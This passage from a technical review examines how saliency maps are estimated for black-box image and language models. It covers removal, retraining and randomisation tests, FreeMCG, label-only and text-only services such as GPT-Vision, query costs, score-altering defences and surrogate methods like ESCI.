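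When Cai and Wunder removed pixels in random order as a control, the result depended heavily on the values that replaced them. The average relative drop in class score was 0.400 with blurred values and 0.743 with random ones, compared with the 0.5 expected if the score fell in proportion to the share of pixels removed. Random values scattered over the image therefore disrupt the network long before most of the original pixels are gone, whichever pixels they replace. Changing the replacement values also reversed the ranking of LIME and RISE.

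A noisy map could benefit from this on the deletion test. Errors in the estimate scatter the top-ranked pixels over the whole image, and blanking scattered pixels may disrupt the network's early layers more than blanking one compact region. The map's deletion score would then improve even though the map was a worse explanation. Scattering would not obviously help on the insertion test, where Zhang and colleagues' estimated maps also scored better.

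Removal tests can also favour coarse maps. Remove and Debias (ROAD) replaces each removed pixel with a noisy linear combination of its neighbours, so that the shape of the removed region gives the classifier as little information as possible. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024) used this test on a ResNet-50 in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*. SHAP, which they used to estimate Shapley values for large groups of pixels, scored best. They treat its result as a reference level for other methods, because SHAP removes pixels to make its maps and the test removes pixels to score them. A low score on a removal test therefore does not show that a gradient is wrong.

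#### Retraining the classifier

The ROAR ("remove and retrain") test trains a new network on images without the pixels that the map ranks highest, then measures its accuracy on test images altered in the same way. A larger drop in accuracy means the removed pixels held more of the useful information.

In the original ROAR experiments, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking. A version of SmoothGrad that averages the squares of the derivatives did better, as did VarGrad, which takes their variance. Ordinary averaging did not help, which counts against the idea that averaging makes a gradient more informative. Both successful methods produce maps without negative values, which fits Cai and colleagues' later finding that negative attributions distort the test.

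Retraining has its own drawback, because the new network may learn to use pixels that the original one ignored. The test therefore measures where the information is in the images, and only indirectly which pixels the original classifier used.

#### Randomising the classifier

Another check replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, often layer by layer starting from the output, and computes the map again for the same images. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, cite work in which some methods gave maps that did not depend on the model or its training data. They also mention that the gradient multiplied by the input tends to act like an edge detector.

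On ImageNet, GEEX multiplies the estimated gradient by the difference between the image and a blurred copy. Subtracting a blurred copy is a standard way to bring out edges, so even a random network's map would have visible outlines.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a more general result about attribution methods that are complete, linear in the model and give zero to features with no effect. The attributions equal the gradient times the difference from the reference, plus a remainder that vanishes if the model is linear. For smooth models and methods that respond only gradually to changes in the model, they bound the remainder by a term proportional to the model's curvature. The bound also grows with the number of features, so it is not very informative for a large photograph.

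The randomisation check can mislead when gradients are estimated. If each run uses fresh noise, two maps that are mostly error look different even when the classifier is the same, so the method appears to pass. If both runs reuse the same noise without centring, both maps contain the average noise multiplied by the level of the classifier's score, which makes them look alike. A fair check would use centring and compare the change in the map after randomisation with the difference between two estimates for the unaltered network.

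Similar maps can also come from different calculations. *Playing the network backward* represents the backward pass as a distribution over routes through the network and measures the distance between two such distributions. This distance separated trained networks from randomised ones even when their maps looked alike. When a map fails the randomisation check, the problem may therefore be that it summarises the calculation poorly, even though the calculation itself depends on the trained weights.

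#### Training on the test

A method can also score well because its designers optimised it for the test. Kavak and Wachinger point out that DiffIG, which uses a diffusion model to choose paths for Integrated Gradients, trains its guidance on the same combination of insertion and deletion scores used to evaluate it. In DiffIG's own experiments, the method still reached 96% to 99% of the best score without this guidance. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that most of the gain came from averaging over several paths, which much simpler methods can also do.

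### FreeMCG: realistic variations instead of noise

Gaussian noise turns a photograph into an image that no camera would take, so the estimated gradient partly reflects how the classifier handles unrealistic inputs. Kim and colleagues' method, FreeMCG, replaces the noise with variations from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. To make a saliency map, FreeMCG works as follows:

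1. Make 100 copies of the image at each of seven noise levels, or 700 in all.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy in a single step. The results are plausible images that differ somewhat from the original.
3. Run every variation through the classifier and record the logits of all classes.
4. Combine the logits into one score. The class to be explained gets a weight of 1 minus its probability for the original image, and every other class gets minus its own probability. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights for explaining the first class are 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1.
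5. Subtract the average variation from each variation and the average score from each score. Multiply the two differences for each variation and average the products.

Step 5 is a centred likelihood-ratio estimate without the division by the noise variance. Kim and colleagues show that, for small variations, it approximates

C ∇ln p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the class and C is the covariance matrix of the variations. Multiplying by C strengthens the gradient in directions in which the variations differ a lot and removes it in directions in which they do not differ at all. Cai and Wunder's blurred noise has the same kind of effect, except that there the matrix only mixes neighbouring pixels. The approximation gets worse as the variations get larger, and the higher noise levels probably change the image too much for it to be accurate.

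Restricting the variations also reduces the number of queries needed. Kim and colleagues' images have 196,608 features, so for a linear score, an estimate from 700 copies with independent noise would have a cosine similarity of only 0.06 with the true gradient. If the variations were spread evenly over 300 directions, 700 copies would give a similarity of 0.84, but only with the part of the gradient that lies in those directions.

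#### Results and cost

On the ROAD test, ResNet-50's accuracy fell faster with FreeMCG's ranking than with the rankings from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or the gradient times the input. RISE, SHAP and another removal-based method did better still. FreeMCG's maps were the most stable under small changes to the image, with an average sensitivity of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for RISE and 1.09 for the plain gradient.

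Kim and colleagues also used the estimates to make counterfactuals, which are images altered just enough for the classifier to choose a different class. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the classifier chose the intended class for 51.5% of FreeMCG's images, compared with 85.8% and 61.7% for two methods with access to true gradients. In a study with 158 participants, however, FreeMCG's images were rated best for visible change towards the new class, similarity to the original and realism. The methods with true gradients often changed the classifier's decision without changing the image in a way that people could recognise.

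A saliency map takes 700 queries to the classifier, fewer than Zhang and colleagues' 1,000 or GEEX's 5,000. It also takes 700 passes through the diffusion model, which the user can run without paying the classifier's provider. The greater difficulty is obtaining a suitable diffusion model. A public one exists for ImageNet, but Kim and colleagues had to train their own for chest X-rays.

#### Does FreeMCG explain the classifier or the diffusion model?

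Suppose that realistic images have three pixels, each with a variance of 1. The second and third pixels always brighten or darken by the same amount, while the first varies independently. For the logit 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0x₃ + 1, multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix gives (2, −3, −3). The third pixel ranks as high as the second, although the classifier ignores it. For the logit 2x₁ + 5x₂ − 5x₃, the result is (2, 0, 0), although changing either of the last two pixels alone has a large effect on the logit.

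Both answers are correct about realistic changes, because a brighter third pixel always comes with a brighter second one, but they are wrong for someone who wants to know which pixels the classifier uses or whether an unusual input could fool it.

One of Kim and colleagues' X-ray examples may show the same problem. When they changed an image of an enlarged heart into one that the classifier considered normal, the heart shrank and the ribs became more distinct. They concluded that the classifier had learned to associate visible ribs with normal X-rays. But they trained the diffusion model on the same collection of X-rays. If ribs are usually clearer in images of normal hearts, the diffusion model could make the ribs clearer as it shrank the heart, even if the classifier ignored them.

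Every FreeMCG map is a weighted sum of differences between images from the diffusion model, and the classifier determines only the weights. Even random weights could therefore produce something that looks like part of the object. An estimate from Gaussian noise is also a weighted sum, but independent noise contains no shapes, so any outline of an object in the estimate must come from the classifier.

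Shuffling the classifier's scores among the variations before step 5 would show how much of a map comes from the diffusion model. Kim and colleagues did not run this test, but they used a diffusion model without text prompts because a prompt such as "a photo of a tiger" could bring the diffusion model's own biases into the explanation.

They also did not compare FreeMCG with SmoothGrad or with an estimate from 700 copies with Gaussian noise, so its good results might come from averaging over many images rather than from the realism of the variations. Kavak and Wachinger's experiments give some reason to suspect this. In them, straight lines from plain Gaussian noise matched or beat paths from diffusion and flow models on deletion and insertion across three data sets and two classifiers. But FreeMCG uses its diffusion model differently, so the result may not carry over.

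### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Someone with white-box access to a network could test the competing explanations on the same photographs. The comparison needs the true gradient, SmoothGrad, the true gradient blurred across pixels, the likelihood-ratio estimate and a random order. Each map should go through deletion tests with blank, blurred and random replacement values, and through a retraining test. The explanations make different predictions:

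| Comparison | Smoothed gradients explain better | True gradients contain fine-grained noise | The tests favour noisy rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad against the blurred true gradient | SmoothGrad scores better | Similar scores | Order depends on the replacement values |
| True gradient with added random error against the true gradient | Worse | Worse | Better on some tests |
| Estimate from 100,000 copies against one from 1,000 | Better, approaching SmoothGrad | Better, especially after blurring | Little change, or worse |

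Testing the last row directly on 1,000 photographs, with 100,000 copies of each, would take 28 hours at 1,000 images a second. A faster way is to compute SmoothGrad with many copies and add random error with the variance that the likelihood-ratio formulas predict. This simulates an estimate for any sample count without further queries, and shows how much error a map can contain before its ranking does no better than a random order.

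## Models that return only a label or text

Some services return only the winning label or a sentence, with no class score. Suppose the lender returns 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and accepts everyone who earns more than 30,000. Let x again be the income above 30,000, in units of 10,000. The true gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, as with a decision tree, so only the smoothed gradient is useful.

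The smoothed score is the probability that a noisy copy lands above the threshold, Φ(x/σ), and its slope is φ(x/σ)/σ. For an applicant who earns 35,000 (x = 0.5), the choice of noise scale makes a large difference:

| Noise scale σ | Noise in income | Smoothed gradient | Average rejections in 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.000015 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.48 | 159 |

With σ = 0.1, all 1,000 queries will almost certainly return an acceptance. Centring then subtracts the applicant's own score of 1 from each result, so the estimate is exactly zero. With σ = 0.5, the centred estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.04.

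When the lender returned probabilities, less noise meant less bias. When it returns only labels, very small noise still gives the correct derivative, but that derivative is zero and explains nothing. The noise scale σ determines how far away a threshold can be and still affect the estimate. With 1,000 noisy copies of the input, at least one is likely to cross the threshold only if the threshold is within about 3.1σ of the input. With 10,000 copies, this range grows only to about 3.7σ.

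With many features, the threshold becomes a boundary between two labels. If the boundary is flat, the smoothed gradient is perpendicular to it and points in the same direction as the gradient of a linear logit. The pattern of the gradient can therefore be estimated from labels, but not its size, because a steep logit and a shallow one with the same boundary give the same labels. The table compares centred estimates from labels with those from exact linear scores on a 224 by 224 colour image.

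| Distance to the boundary | Copies needed, relative to exact scores | Cosine with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 times | 0.065 |
| σ | 2.3 times | 0.054 |
| 2σ | 7.6 times | 0.030 |
| 3σ | 69 times | 0.010 |

Labels are informative near the decision boundary but almost useless far from it. In the earlier linear example, with a logit of 10 and a gradient of length 10, the logit reaches zero at a distance of 1. If the label changes there, the boundary is 10σ away for σ = 0.1, and we wouldn't expect any noisy copy to cross it, however many we could realistically sample. To bring the boundary within 2σ, σ would have to be at least 0.5, which is half the pixel range.

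### Turning labels and text into numbers

Zhang and colleagues propose a finer measure of error than right or wrong for classifiers that return only a label. They use WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific, and count the steps between the returned label and the correct one. For an image of a dog, the wrong breed is then a smaller error than "fire engine". If the label of the original image is correct, its distance is zero, so the estimate needs no further centring and copies that keep the correct label contribute nothing to it.

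The hierarchy affects the resulting map. Suppose brightening one pixel can change the label from "cat" to "dog", four steps away in WordNet, and brightening another can change it to "sofa", twelve steps away. If both boundaries are equally distant, the second pixel gets three times the gradient of the first entirely because of WordNet, even though the classifier is equally sensitive to both pixels.

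For models that answer in text, Zhang and colleagues suggest two approaches. The first is to ask the model to complete a fixed sentence with a WordNet category, then count steps as before. The second is to use another, open-source model to convert the answer and the correct answer into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

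Their only measured result with labels comes from an attack on Google's Vision API, in which they tried to change the labels of 50 photographs using at most 10,000 queries each. They succeeded on 41, 33 and 25 photographs under three increasingly strict limits on the change to the image, while the best rival method succeeded on 32, 17 and 14. Their advantage was 28.1% under the loosest limit, a figure they report as the average, and 94% and 79% under the other two. As with their other attacks, this success is only weak evidence that the estimated gradients were accurate.

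### The GPT-Vision demonstration

Zhang and colleagues also made saliency maps for GPT-Vision, an OpenAI model that gives text answers to questions about images. In one example, the model compared the speeds of two cars and wrongly named the left one as slower. The map, based on embedding similarity, highlighted the left car and almost ignored the right one. They concluded that the model could not infer speed from the image.

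Other examples used the fixed sentence. For a picture with a cat and a dog, the map changed with the animal chosen as the target. The map missed some of the sheep in a picture of many, and it covered only part of an apple. Zhang and colleagues also chose wrong targets on purpose. When the target for a picture of a house was "church", the map included a patch of sky above the roof, which they interpreted as where the top of a church would be.

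The demonstration consists only of such examples, with no measurement of error. Nobody outside OpenAI can compute the true gradient for comparison, but recomputing a map with fresh noise would have shown how much of it was random. Applying the same text-only procedure to an open model would also have allowed a comparison with the gradient from backpropagation.

The maps, like the preprint's deletion and insertion scores, are hard to reconcile with a setting of 1,000 copies. Their recognisable shapes probably depended on coarser noise or on smoothing the finished map.

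The evidence is not enough to support the conclusion about speed. A map could highlight the left car because the model compared the cars badly, or because it ignored the question and described the more prominent car.

### What a map explains when a second model supplies the number

If a second model scores the text, the map explains both models together. When noise changes the answer from "the left car" to "the car on the left", the meaning stays the same, but the embedding may shift, and the map then marks pixels that affect the wording. The map can also miss pixels that change the meaning, because two sentences that differ only in "left" and "right" may have very similar embeddings.

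*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) introduces the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns output text into a number. If the model provides probabilities for its words, the scalarizer can be the log probability of the original answer, which needs no second model. If the model returns only text, the scalarizer measures how similar a new answer is to the original. One version uses a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another, which should distinguish "left" from "right" better than an embedding.

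These scalarizers compare new answers with the model's original answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues compare them with the correct answer. The choice matters most when the model is wrong. In the car example, similarity to the original answer would show which pixels keep the model answering "left", while similarity to the correct answer shows which pixels move it towards or away from "right". The second map helps find out how to correct the model, but it does not directly explain the mistake.

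One test is to make the same map with two different scalarizers, which requires no extra model queries because both can use the same stored answers. Where the maps disagree, at least one of them reflects the scalarizer.

### Rounded and randomly sampled scores

Even a service that does return scores may round them or vary them at random. Suppose that each returned score contains a fresh error with mean zero and variance s². The estimator multiplies this error by the noise and divides by σ², which adds

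s²/(nσ²)

to the variance of every feature's estimate. Centring cannot remove an error that differs from copy to copy, so σ still has a practical lower limit.

Rounding to two decimals produces errors of up to 0.005 in either direction, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. They behave like random errors as long as the noise moves the score by at least half a rounding step. If the noise moves it less, the gradient estimate is biased. The next table shows this for the lender's probability model, Φ(4x), with its output rounded to two decimals. It compares two applicants who earn 30,000 and 30,031, and the true gradient is 1.60 for both.

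| Noise scale σ | Average estimate, probability 0.500 | Average estimate, probability 0.505 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.002 | 1.17 | 2.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.06 | 3.99 |

With σ = 0.001, the noise typically moves the probability by 0.0016. The first applicant's probability is in the middle of the range that rounds to 0.50, so the model returns 0.50 for almost every copy and the estimated slope is close to zero. The second applicant's probability is at the edge between rounding to 0.50 and rounding to 0.51, so the jump between the two values makes the estimated slope too steep. More copies would not correct either estimate.

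Rounding loses more information when the model is confident. A logit of 10 corresponds to a probability of 0.99995, which the service reports as 1.00. In the linear image example with σ = 0.1, only about one copy in 800,000 would bring the probability below 0.995 and change the reported number, so the rounded probability is little more useful than a label for that image.

Language models usually sample their words at random, so the same query can get different answers. If a model answers "yes" with probability p, a single answer has a variance of p(1 − p). When p is 0.5, this variance is 0.25, which is 30,000 times the variance from rounding to two decimals. For the first applicant, with σ = 0.01 and 1,000 copies, replacing exact probabilities with random yes-or-no answers raises the typical error of the centred estimate from 0.07 to 1.58, about as large as the gradient.

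Random answers still have an advantage over fixed labels because their average over many queries approaches the underlying probability, which has a useful gradient even far from the boundary. A model that always gives its most likely answer does not reveal that probability.

### The price of 1,000 to 10,000 queries

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Tokens are the units in which these models process text and images. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* divides an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies the number of patches by 1.2, which gives 1,229 tokens for a 1024 by 1024 pixel image. By the same rule, a 224 by 224 image counts as 59 tokens.

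The estimates below assume this token count for both models, a question of 50 tokens and an answer of 10.

| Image and model | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024, Astra | $10.60 | $106 |
| 1024 × 1024, Sol | $2.70 | $27 |
| 224 × 224, Astra | $1.30 | $13 |
| 224 × 224, Sol | $0.32 | $3.20 |

Providers also charge for the tokens a model uses to reason before answering. At 500 reasoning tokens per answer, 10,000 queries to Astra with the larger image would cost about $306. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation, the model accepts images but returns only text, and batch processing halves its price. Its rate limits allow 5,000 to 15,000 requests a minute, so time is not much of an obstacle. Google Cloud charges for its Vision service by the image, but the first 1,000 uses of a feature each month are free, which is enough for one small explanation.

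A single map is therefore affordable, but an accurate one may not be. For a linear score, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.9 takes about 640,000 exact, centred queries on the small image, or roughly $810 with Astra. The large image has 3.1 million features and would need 13.4 million queries, costing about $143,000. Shrinking the image, or adding noise to patches instead of single pixels, saves far more than switching to a cheaper model.

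### Defences that alter the scores

Queries that explain a model can also help someone fool it, so researchers have developed defences that distort the returned scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the logits by a random factor, which changes the confidence scores but keeps the winning label the same. This adds random error to the scores used to make a saliency map, and the error has the most effect when σ is small.

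*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that alters the probabilities in a fixed way, so that estimated gradients point away from the true one. This biases the estimates, so extra queries do not help. The winning label again stays the same, so an honest user might never notice. Both defences were designed and tested against attacks, and neither paper measures the damage to explanations.

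### ZOO-Prune: measuring sensitivity without its direction

Forward passes are much more efficient when the user needs only the size of a response. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ZOO-Prune*, use them to speed up vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model may split a single image into 2,880 tokens, many of them redundant. ZOO-Prune removes most of them before they reach the language model:

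1. Take the vector that represents each image token, and add and subtract small noise in 64 random directions.
2. Pass the results through the projection layer, a small part of the network that connects the image encoder to the language model.
3. Average the size of the change in the layer's output. This is the token's sensitivity.
4. Select tokens one at a time, favouring those that are sensitive and unlike the tokens already selected.

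The method needs only 64 directions because it never multiplies the response by the noise, so it does not estimate the direction of a gradient. For a linear score, the average size of 64 responses gives the gradient's length to within about 9%, however many features there are.

On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model, ZOO-Prune kept 95.4% of the original performance with 160 of the 2,880 tokens and made the model up to 2.3 times faster. Choosing tokens only for sensitivity kept 91.2%, and choosing them only for variety kept 92.4%, so the gain came from combining the two.

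ZOO-Prune needs access to the projection layer, which a commercial service does not offer. Its sensitivities also explain an answer poorly, because the projection layer processes the image without the question, so they are the same whether the user asks about the colour of a car or its speed. Kim and colleagues use the layer in place of the whole image encoder because it takes less computation. The token rankings from the layer and the encoder were only moderately correlated, at 0.55 and 0.49 on two data sets.

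### Surrogates for language models

Methods for explaining text classifications usually remove or replace parts of the prompt, as GEFA does. *LAMP* (2025) instead perturbs the model's explanation. It prompts the model for a probability and a weighted list of the factors behind its classification, then repeatedly changes the weights at random and prompts for a new probability. It then fits a ridge regression of the probabilities on the weights. The slopes describe how the probability changes with the weight on each stated factor, but these factors may not be the ones that produced the original classification.

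*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents ESCI, a system that explains a model's answers without querying the model for each explanation. The model's answers to many prompts are collected once and used to train a surrogate network that scores how well a prompt and an answer fit together. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the answer. ESCI has 181 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for one of the models it explains.

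Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries, and explaining a prompt afterwards takes none. A version of LIME that removes sentences at random used 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total when there are more than 20 prompts to explain. This comparison favors ESCI, because the prompts had about 15 sentences and removing them one at a time would take only 16 queries per prompt. Compared with that method, ESCI uses fewer queries only when there are more than 1,250 prompts.

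To test the explanations, Rezaee and colleagues gave the model only the selected sentences, then only the remaining ones, and measured how well each new answer preserved the original sentence. The table shows the difference between the two results for Llama-3.1-8B, and a higher number is better. The three columns correspond to different ways of turning the answer into a number.

| Method | Entailment | Embedding similarity | Log probability |
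|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME did better than ESCI on all three measures. Simple word matching did worse than ESCI on entailment but far better on the other two, so the choice of scalarizer can reverse the ranking of explanation methods. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the main standard and write that ESCI beats the models' explanations of their own answers. This is true for Llama, but on Gemma-2-9B the model's own explanation scored higher than ESCI (0.289 versus 0.228).

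The test also favours methods that select many sentences. Selecting the whole prompt would preserve the answer as well as possible and leave nothing for the second half of the test, so it would get an excellent score without showing which sentences matter. A fairer comparison would have every method select the same number of sentences.
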